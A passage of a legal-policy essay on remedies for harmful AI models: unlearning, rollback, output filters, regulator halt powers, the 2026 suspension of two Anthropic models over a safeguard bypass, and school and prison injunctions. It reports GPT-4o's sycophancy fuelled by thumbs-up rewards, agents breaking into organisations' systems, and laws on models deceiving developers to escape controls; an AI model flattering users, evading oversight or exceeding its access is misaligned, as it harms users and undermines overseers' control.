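Unlearning methods are meant to approximate the result of retraining with a small fraction of the computation. A simple one runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. This may take hours or days on a small model. If unlearning reliably removed the data, it would be an attractive remedy for courts, because the plaintiff would get what retraining provides and the developer could keep its model.

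Experiments suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) covered 36 unlearned versions of a model that reads both images and text. Of the questions that one unlearned model now got wrong in a set of science questions, it answered 25% correctly in every reordering of the same answer options. For a model retrained without those questions, the figure was 6%. On a second set, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect did not appear everywhere. But a court-appointed expert who tested the first unlearned model only with the options in their original order would have concluded that it had forgotten far more than it had.

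Knowledge removed from a model can also come back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared a new unlearning method with several older ones. When the researchers tested whether the removal would last, the model quickly recovered the knowledge that the older methods had removed. The new method resisted recovery better but still fell short of retraining.

Repeated unlearning requests can also damage a model, which matters if thousands of authors sue one after another. *ICU-Bench* (2026) put models through as many as 100 unlearning requests in a row. Before any unlearning, one model scored about 66 out of 100 on image questions about material it was supposed to keep. With a simple method, that score fell to 56 after one request, 17 after ten and almost zero after twenty. A gentler method kept the score at 54 after 100 requests but left much of the unwanted knowledge in place,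 as the model still scored 47, down from 66, on the latest material it was supposed to forget.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about leading commercial models. *FIT to Forget* (2026), for example, tested open models with 6 to 14 billion weights. It also had to use invented data, because the researchers could not get the original training data and so could not retrain the models without part of it for comparison. A developer has that data and could run a much better test. Until one does, a judge should be wary of treating unlearning as equivalent to retraining, though unlearning may be enough if the plaintiff mainly wants a model to stop repeating something.

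### Returning to an earlier version

If an update introduces a fault, the developer can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

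OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and had noticed a problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the software adds to every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer can therefore change the behaviour of a widely used model within hours and, if it has a suitable version ready, replace the model within days.

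OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update. OpenAI at first attributed the problem to several changes that had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

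An order that merely required OpenAI to test its models before release would not have prevented this. A useful order would specify which behaviour to test for and who can stop a release when experts' judgements conflict with the test results. It would also require the developer to monitor the model after release. Even then, the order would miss some faults that nobody had thought to list in advance.

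Rollback costs little if the developer has kept the old version, but users lose whatever the update improved, which may include fixes for other dangers. In the Small error case, the older model might get the tax form right but many other questions wrong. An inspector with access to the servers can verify a rollback by comparing the weights in use with the archived copy. Rollback does not fix a fault that all the versions share. In the Books case, every earlier version may have trained on the same pirated files.

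### Output filters and limits on users

A developer can add a simple output filter within days and apply it to everyone who uses the model through its servers. Regulators may also accept filters. A new classifier, which sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, ended the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Even a very accurate filter blocks many harmless conversations if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100,000 of a billion weekly conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the others. It blocks 99,000 harmful conversations and about a million harmless ones, so roughly ten of every eleven blocked conversations are harmless. The developer can make the filter less sensitive to reduce wrongful blocks, but it will then miss more harmful conversations.

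In copyright cases it is harder to separate what a filter should block from what it should allow, because no program can reliably distinguish a parody of Mickey Mouse from an infringing copy. A filter also has to recognise whatever it blocks. To keep one woman's face out of new images, the developer may have to store pictures of her or data derived from them, which she might not want.

Outsiders can test filters more easily than they can test changes to the weights. They can send requests through ordinary accounts and count the failures. The developer should not know which accounts they use, since it could filter those accounts more strictly.

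The least drastic order leaves the model unchanged and limits who can use it or what it can do for them. A court might require age checks, or allow only verified professionals to use certain features. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining access limits with changes to training, so that a developer trains a model without dangerous knowledge and lets trusted users connect it to a database that contains some of that knowledge. Access limits can take effect as soon as the developer can check people's identities, but the checks require personal data and wrongly exclude some people. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agent's own developer was using it.

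### Whether a later fix cures an earlier wrong

All these measures come after the training. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that no such measure can undo copyright infringement that took place during training. They assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, so that the repaired model answers every prompt exactly as a retrained one would. They then give several reasons why the developer should remain liable:

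1. Infringement is complete when the developer copies the work. A thief who returns a stolen watch has still stolen it.
2. The weights are a stable file from which someone might recover the protected text, so the model may itself be an unlawful copy even if a filter hides the text.
3. The developer may have broken a licence, a website's terms or unfair competition law, and a defence under copyright law does not excuse that.
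4. The developer keeps the benefit of having built its model sooner and more cheaply.

The first reason is sound, but it supports damages more clearly than an injunction. A completed wrong entitles the author to damages even if the developer later fixes the model. An American injunction also requires irreparable injury, and a perfect fix would be strong evidence that none remained.

The second argument conflicts with the assumption of a perfect fix. If the repaired model answers every prompt as a model retrained without the book would, prompts can recover no more of the book from it than from the retrained model. Someone might still find traces of the book by examining the weights. The argument is stronger against the imperfect unlearning that developers can actually perform, because experiments have found knowledge left in such models that ordinary questions did not reveal.

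The whole position also assumes that training on protected works without permission is infringement. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware court took that view of a legal research tool trained on a competitor's material, but Judge Alsup took the opposite view in *Bartz*.

Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that developers save copies of a model frequently during training. If a source turned out to be unlawful, the developer would return to the last copy made before the model trained on it and resume training without it. This would work well for a dataset added near the end of training. It would avoid almost no retraining in the Books case if the developer had mixed the books evenly through the data. With 482,000 books spread over 15 trillion tokens, a new book would begin every 31 million tokens on average, so the last clean copy would come from the first few moments of training.

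### A ladder of copyright remedies

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, are more open to technical remedies. They worry mainly that a developer could train a new model on the output of an unlawfully trained one, which would hide where the text came from. They borrow an idea from criminal procedure, where courts often exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search.

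Under their proposal, a court must first find that the training of the original model infringed copyright. It then presumes that any model derived mainly from that model's weights or answers is tainted too. The developer can rebut this by proving that the new model has an independent, lawful origin, or that it has removed the taint by retraining or verified unlearning. If it fails, the judge chooses from a graded ladder of remedies:

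- a targeted injunction, which might disable the tainted part of a model or ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken
- money, in the form of damages, profits from the infringement or a continuing royalty
- in exceptional cases, destruction of the model

The presumption would help with successor models, because the developer, not the author, has the training records. But it depends on a court's finding, and a settlement like the one in *Bartz* avoids a final judgment. Mukherjee and Chang also treat training on pirated copies as a possible source of taint, while Alsup separated the piracy from the training.

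The targeted injunction suits a model with a separate component trained on the stolen works, such as an add-on for writing romance novels. It doesn't suit a model that learned from the books throughout its training, because no part of that model contains only what it learned from them. A temporary ban of six months might match the time the developer saved by not buying and scanning the books, but by the time of judgment the model could be three years old and hardly used. Banning it would then cost the developer almost nothing, while banning the current model might cost billions.

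Verified unlearning is not yet a reliable way to rebut the presumption either. Mukherjee and Chang would require independent audits with methods fixed in advance, and would accept technical probes of the model only as supporting evidence. Few developers could pass such an audit without retraining. In the Books case, a royalty is the easiest of these remedies to administer because it requires no change to the model, although someone must still set the rate.

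### Writing a retraining order for the Books case

Suppose a court nevertheless decides to order retraining. To avoid the vagueness that counted against the publishers' request in *Concord*, the order might contain these terms:

1. After twelve months, the developer must stop offering the models named in the order, and any model trained from their weights or mainly on their answers.
2. No replacement may train on a file that reproduces more than 200 consecutive words of any of the 482,000 listed books, ignoring small errors in copying.
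3. Before training, the developer must give a neutral expert a list of every training file, with a digital fingerprint of each, and let the expert search the files.
4. The developer must keep the training program, its logs and regular copies of the weights, so that the expert can trace the finished model back to the listed files.
5. Before release, the expert must compare the old and new models and report to the court.

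The order would have to include the list of books to satisfy Rule 65(d). The 200-word limit would leave most book reviews unaffected. Allowing for small errors matters because a pirated scan with one misread word in every hundred would never match the book exactly for 200 words in a row.

Searching the data is feasible. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their dataset in about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. At the same speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about six weeks, or four days with ten times as many chips. The search would still miss some copies. If it found 99.9% of the books, 482 would remain. The order should therefore say whether leaving them in would be a breach or only something to correct in the next model.

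The expert could check a random sample of 300 listed books. If none was in the training files, the expert could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed books remained. The fingerprints would show whether the developer had later swapped the files. The expert also needs the logs and intermediate copies, because running the training again would not reproduce exactly the same weights.

For the final comparison, the expert could borrow a design from research on unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) measures how much of a set of books a model can repeat word for word, how much information about them it retains and how useful it remains for other purposes. In the Books case, word-for-word copying should fall sharply, but the order should not require the removal of all information about the books from the model.

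The judge would also have to say whether the developer may buy the books and train on them again. Alsup's ruling would allow this, and the 482,000 books would cost about $10 million at $20 each. The developer would then spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a model much like the old one, and each author would gain the sale of one copy. If the court held instead that training required permission, the order would have to bar training on the text of the books from any source, including copies the developer had bought.

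## Orders by regulators to restrict or withdraw a model

A court would order a developer to retrain a model only after the plaintiffs had won, which could take years. Some regulators can order a halt within days, on preliminary evidence and without waiting for anyone to sue, and courts can review the order afterwards. Perez writes that such powers exist in almost every field of regulation, including aviation, rail and export control.

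Not every regulator can order a halt. An American workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can only warn them and their employer and recommend that the government go to court. The European Commission can itself demand a halt to an AI model, but the American state laws on the most capable models give no official that power.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out its main power over general purpose models under the AI Act. "Where necessary and appropriate", it can request that a developer:

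1. comply with the basic duties of all such developers, which include having a copyright policy
2. reduce a systemic risk, meaning roughly a danger of large-scale harm, if an official evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
3. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The word "request" is misleading, because a developer that fails to comply, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The percentage is the higher figure for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The EU's courts can review a fine and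 cancel, reduce or increase it.

Withdrawal stops a product from being supplied to anyone new, while recall also disables or takes back what people already have. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the two have almost the same effect, because the developer can end everyone's access. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would remove the official download, but a recall could not disable or take back the copies people already have.

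Many of these cases may end in negotiation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law.

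The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, left Article 93 unchanged. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, so the office is now responsible for ChatGPT as well as the GPT models behind it.

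Christoph had warned in May that the office was too small even for its existing job, and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general purpose models by 2030. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the enforcement team the EU announced in July had 38 people.

### The first months of enforcement

So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

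The break-ins by AI agents led the Commission to speak more bluntly. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The AI Office has also asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic for information about a model that entered three organisations' systems. It sent these requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

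It is unclear whether the Commission could have ordered a halt in either case, because both models were still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's position that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, answers that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that experts disagree on how the powers apply to unreleased models.

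Both may be right. A developer can owe duties over a model in training, but an order to withdraw a model that was never on the market achieves nothing. A request to reduce the risk fits the Agent case better. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators might restrict such a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. But the Commission must evaluate the model before it can request this, and Pandit points out that by then the developer may say it has shut that model down and is using another.

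The Small error case is unlikely to reach the Commission, because a $5 mistake on a tax form is not a systemic risk. In the Books case, the Commission could demand a proper copyright policy but could not award the authors money.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws rely on disclosure by the largest developers, which must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

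Laws in California and New York require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Perez observes that neither law lets any official interrupt the model during or after such an incident. A developer that reports on time could keep the model running without breaking the reporting rule.

The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a fine may be enough to make a company file a report, but it is unlikely to make one withdraw a profitable model. The reports may matter more because they can prompt others to act. An attorney general who learns of a danger can ask a court for an injunction under consumer protection law. Florida has sought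 such an injunction against OpenAI.

State laws on companion chatbots come closer to the Self-harm case. Perez counts 13 of them in 12 states, all passed within 18 months. Each requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have gone further. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the message and decided what to do. The bill would also have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment.

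The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model after certain incidents. It would also require the developer to preserve the weights and records, which investigators would need. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

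### Sexual images

In the Images case, lawmakers have imposed duties directly on platforms, so victims don't need a court order. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it or their representative. Within that time, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties.

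The Act works only after someone has posted the image and the victim has found out. Other people may save the image in the meantime, and a user who still has the model can make a slightly different picture that is not an identical copy. The duty also falls on the platform that shows the image, so the Act does not change the model.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. Lawmakers had in mind "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. The ban is easier to apply to an app sold for that purpose than to a general image model whose developer has installed filters but which still produces such images for users determined to get round them.

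The Commission can also use older laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, after sexualised images made with Grok appeared on the site.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most drastic order a US government agency has given about a general purpose model came in June 2026 and was not based on any AI law.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The underlying model was good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In Fable 5, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

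On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

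The government cited national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. It did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

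Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government had not published its evidence. Anthropic had a financial interest in playing down the danger. The government may have had good reasons to keep details of a working attack secret, but it could have shown them to a judge or an independent expert.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government restored access in stages, first loosening the restrictions on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department revoked the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

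The government had used an export control, which regulates who may receive a technology, but it was worried about what the model could do for anyone who knew the bypass, including Americans. An order to block the bypass would have fit that worry better and spared most users, but the weakness would have remained while Anthropic built the classifier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Those controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but hundreds of millions of people might have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

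### Halt, repair, proof and return

Aviation regulators have a much more developed procedure for taking a product out of service and letting it return. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the day after the second crash. European regulators followed on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13, all before anyone had established the cause. The FAA's order took effect immediately, though planes already in the air could finish their flights.

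Investigators traced the crashes to flight control software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and to failures in pilot training and in the approval of the aircraft. Boeing had to change the software, and pilots needed new training. The FAA had set no date for the aircraft's return, and it lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months. Even then, each aircraft needed the specified corrections before it could fly again.

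Perez finds nothing like this sequence in AI governance. The June suspension did include a halt, a repair and a return, but nobody had said in advance what Anthropic would have to prove. Blocking one demonstrated bypass is also weaker proof than recertifying an aircraft, because people trying to misuse a model look for new ways to defeat the repair, which is not a problem when fixing a faulty sensor.

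Grounding an aircraft for 20 months would be a poor precedent for most AI faults, because a developer might release several new versions in that time. In a milder example from car regulation, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States in December 2023 because its Autosteer feature did too little to keep drivers attentive. The company sent the cars a software update with more alerts and restrictions, and none had to be taken off the road.

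A developer can repair a hosted model in the same way, but Tesla's recall also shows why a quick repair should be followed by proof that it fixed the problem. In April 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update worked, because some of the updated cars had crashed.

These regulators also have the advantage of controlling approvals or permits that companies need. An aircraft needs official approval before it can fly, and California could suspend the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023 because Cruise needed a state permit to operate. No American law requires a permit to release a general purpose model, and an executive order signed shortly before the June suspension expressly declined to authorise such a requirement.

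### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how well existing powers work. It found no stop in about 80% of incidents. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400 under rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

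Something stopped the system in 241 of these:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Regulators therefore stopped more systems than courts did, though developers stopped more than either.

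In the other 972 incidents, Perez asked what could have stopped the system. In 340, someone had the means to stop it but did not use them. In 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. For agents, the missing element was usually technology (30 of 35 incidents). An agent is hard to halt because it acts in several places at once. Other computers may still carry out instructions it sent before the developer switched off the model, and if a deployer cuts off one tool, the agent may find another.

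The database covers only reported incidents, and a danger that someone quietly averted rarely makes the news, so 80% is not the failure rate for AI in general. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one hit a small child in 2016, but he recorded no stop. Such a withdrawal could still protect other people from the same harm, which is the main purpose of a regulator's order.

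The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but two coders who each chose "no stop" at random four times in five would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents. Perez checked 24 difficult incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five. He also chose to treat deepfakes and similar content as showing a lack of legal authority, which explains some of the gap between 506 and 126. Someone who thinks platforms cannot reliably detect such content would count many of those incidents as technical failures.

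His survey of the law depends less on such judgements. Of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. Article 93 is the only one of these provisions that applies to general purpose models themselves. Some of the others are broadly worded. In South Korea, for example, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies, with no institution to support it, would work in an emergency.

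### The risk of halting the wrong thing

Regulators who can halt a product before a trial will sometimes halt one that is safe. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling, and companies that served the rigs sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked the suspension. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded.

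The department withdrew the suspension and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because his injunction had covered only the first suspension. The companies therefore gained little from winning in court. Some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost along the coast.

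A halt to a popular model would affect many people, nearly all of them using it lawfully. Officials may also be too ready to order one, since the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent but will hardly notice the benefits lost in a halt. A government could even use the power to punish a developer it dislikes, and nobody can rule that out if it doesn't publish the order or its reasons, as happened in June.

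Waiting can also be a mistake, because a regulator that must prove the cause of a harm before acting will often act too late. After the first 737 MAX crash, regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months, and a second crash then killed 157 people.

A rough calculation shows that a narrow restriction can be worth ordering even when a full halt is not. Suppose a full halt costs lawful users $20 million a day and the repair will take 20 days, for a total of $400 million. If the flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss in that time, the expected loss is $200 million, so the halt costs more than it saves. At 10%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the halt is worth it. The regulator will rarely know which probability is closer to the truth. But if it can block only the risky requests at a cost of $1 million a day, and this halves the expected loss, the restriction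 is worth ordering in both cases.

A regulator can order a narrow halt only if the developer can carry it out. Perez would require those who run AI agents to maintain the ability to stop them at each point where a stop is possible. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence. Developers would have to pay for the stopping controls before anything went wrong, and some would never need them. But a regulator that acted on a mistaken suspicion could then switch off one function for a week instead of withdrawing the whole model.

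## How courts came to supervise schools and prisons

A state cannot close its schools or empty its prisons for repairs the way a regulator can ground an aircraft until its maker has repaired it. American judges who found such institutions unlawful therefore had to change them while they stayed open. The judges used structural injunctions, which are orders that reorganise how an institution works and keep it under the court's continuing supervision.

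### What makes an injunction structural

*The Civil Rights Injunction* (Fiss, 1978) introduced the term "structural injunction" to distinguish these orders from two simpler kinds. A preventive injunction forbids particular acts, such as turning away black voters at the next election. A reparative injunction makes the defendant correct the effects of a past wrong, for example by rerunning a tainted election. A structural injunction is used when the way an institution is organised is itself the wrong. If a county runs one set of schools for white children and another for black children, an order to stop discriminating doesn't settle which school each child should attend, who should teach there or how the buses should run.

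Two years earlier, *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) had described the same change from the judge's side. In a traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about something that has already happened, the judge acts as an umpire, and the case ends when the loser pays for the harm. In what Chayes called public law litigation, the outcome affects many people who are not in court, and the judge has to predict what will work. The parties negotiate most of the remedy, and the judge stays to supervise it. Chayes observes that if a mental patient has a right to treatment, it isn't enough to order the hospital's superintendent to "cease to deny" it. Someone has to plan the treatment, pay for it and check that it happens.

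Chayes calls such relief forward-looking. Fiss points out that it also depends on an existing wrong, since a court is unlikely to reorganise an institution just because it might break the law later.

Judges had used these methods before the civil rights cases. According to Chayes, federal judges reorganised more than 1,000 railroads through court-appointed receivers between 1870 and 1933. The school cases later made such orders familiar and, to many people, legitimate.

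### Schools

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but it put off deciding on a remedy for a year. In its second *Brown* decision (1955), it sent the cases back to local federal judges and told them to ensure that black children were admitted to the schools "with all deliberate speed". School boards would draw up the plans, and the judges would keep the cases until the change was complete. The Court set no deadline and no test of success, and many southern boards used the delay to do as little as possible.

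New Kent County in Virginia had two schools, one for each race. From 1965 it let families choose between them. In three years no white child chose the black school, and about 85% of the county's black children still attended it. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the board had to dismantle the old system, not just stop assigning pupils by race, and that it needed a plan that "promises realistically to work now". After *Green*, judges could assess a board by its results, including which schools pupils and teachers were in.

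Desegregation was harder to achieve in cities, where the neighbourhoods themselves were segregated. Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina had about 84,000 pupils, and sending them to the nearest school would have left many schools almost entirely black. When the board failed to produce an acceptable plan, the judge appointed an education expert, John Finger, to help design one. The resulting plan bused children between distant neighbourhoods, and the Supreme Court unanimously approved it in *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971). The Court said that judges have broad power to remedy past wrongs, but that the nature of the violation determines the scope of the remedy. Supporters of ambitious decrees have cited that broad power ever since, while opponents have argued from the requirement that a remedy match the violation.

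### Prisons

For most of the 20th century, federal judges refused to hear complaints about conditions in state prisons, a policy lawyers called the hands-off doctrine. One of the first cases to break with it came from Arkansas, which kept most of its prisoners on two farms where armed prisoners did much of the guarding. In *Holt v. Sarver*, Judge J. Smith Henley ruled against the isolation cells in 1969 and against the whole prison system in 1970. He reasoned that conditions can add up to cruel and unusual punishment even if each might be tolerable alone. He told the state to draw up a plan and report on its progress.

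The Arkansas case reached the Supreme Court as *Hutto v. Finney* (1978). When it began, staff were putting an average of four prisoners, and sometimes ten or eleven, in windowless eight-by-ten-foot isolation cells and feeding them fewer than 1,000 calories a day. In 1976, after finding the cells still overcrowded, the trial court limited stays in isolation to 30 days. The state objected that the Constitution contains no such limit, but the Supreme Court upheld the order because the state had repeatedly failed to fix the problem under earlier orders and a time limit was easy to enforce. A defendant's record of failure can therefore justify a more specific order than the Constitution would otherwise require.

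Courts eventually found prison conditions unconstitutional in 41 states, according to Sabel and Simon's *Destabilization Rights* (2004). The paper quotes the scholars Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin, who found that judges in ten states had intervened in nearly every part of every prison. Some orders specified the wattage of light bulbs and how often prisoners could shower.

### Ruiz v. Estelle

The Texas prison case went through every stage of a structural injunction over 30 years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ruiz v. Estelle* recounts that it began in 1972, when a prisoner named David Ruiz filed a handwritten complaint. Judge William Wayne Justice combined it with seven other suits, found lawyers for the prisoners and ordered the US government to appear. The government then joined the prisoners' side and investigated the prisons. Three Supreme Court justices objected that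 the government had become an "involuntary coplaintiff".

The trial began in October 1978 and lasted 159 days. According to Tarlton Law Library's *Prison Reform*, Judge Justice heard 349 witnesses and could look at a life-size model of a 45-square-foot cell. In December 1980 he ruled that overcrowding, inadequate medical care, unfair discipline and several other conditions were unconstitutional, each on its own and in combination. He then told the two sides to negotiate a remedy.

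The parties agreed on part of a remedy in a 1981 consent decree, which covered matters such as work safety, the use of chemical agents, and the diet and medical checks of prisoners in solitary confinement. They could not agree on the most expensive issues, including overcrowding and health care, so Judge Justice settled those by injunction. He also appointed a special master, Vincent Nathan, to monitor compliance. Nathan's office could enter any prison, read any file, interview anyone, hold hearings and report its findings to the judge.

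Texas appealed. In 1982 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed that the conditions were unconstitutional but narrowed the remedy. Justice had required 60 square feet for each prisoner, and the appeals court reduced that to 40. It also struck out his orders on parole and temporary release, which it thought intruded too far into the state's affairs.

The two sides kept changing the terms. In 1982 Texas agreed to stop using "building tenders", prisoners it had allowed to control and punish others. In 1985 it accepted limits on how many people each prison could hold, and in return the prisoners' lawyers gave up their demand for stricter limits. A year later the state asked to hold more people without building anything new. Judge Justice refused, and the appeals court upheld his decision. He also rejected Governor Mark White's proposal to house 300 prisoners in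 National Guard barracks for six months, because the barracks lacked the required education and recreation facilities. Angry letters followed, some of which are held at Tarlton Law Library.

Negotiation did not always secure compliance. On December 31, 1986, Justice (1986) held state officials in civil contempt in *Ruiz v. McCotter* for failing to carry out several of the orders. He threatened fines of up to about $800,000 a day. Civil contempt is meant to make a party comply, not to punish it, so the state could avoid the fines by doing what it had promised.

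By 1990 Justice wanted to bring the case towards an end and ordered the parties to negotiate a final judgment. He approved it in December 1992, noting "remarkable and palpable changes" in the prisons. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the final judgment replaced the earlier orders and ended his authority over some subjects but kept it over many others.

In April 1996 Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which lets a state ask a court to end an old prison order. The court must end it unless the judge finds that prisoners' rights are still being violated. Texas applied within a month. Judge Justice refused, partly because he thought sections of the Act were unconstitutional. In 1999 he held a hearing that lasted about three weeks and found that guards were still using excessive force, prisoners were still unsafe and conditions in solitary confinement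 were still unlawful. The appeals court upheld the Act in 2001 and told him to decide which parts of the decree remained necessary. He kept the orders on those three problems and ended most of the rest.

In December 2001, the Texas House Research Organization's *Ruiz Litigation Update* (2001) reported that Judge Justice's supervision would presumptively end the following July, though Texas was still appealing. The parties settled before then, and Justice signed the final order on June 17, 2002 (Smith, *Landmark Prison Oversight Case Ends*, 2002). Brorby and Rountree write in *Texas' Historic Ruiz Lawsuit Settled* that the prisoners' lawyers were ready to begin another round of litigation, but that after the 1996 Act the only question was when and how the case would end.

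### Masters, monitors and receivers

A judge with hundreds of other cases cannot inspect every cell or classroom, so most structural injunctions rely on someone who can.

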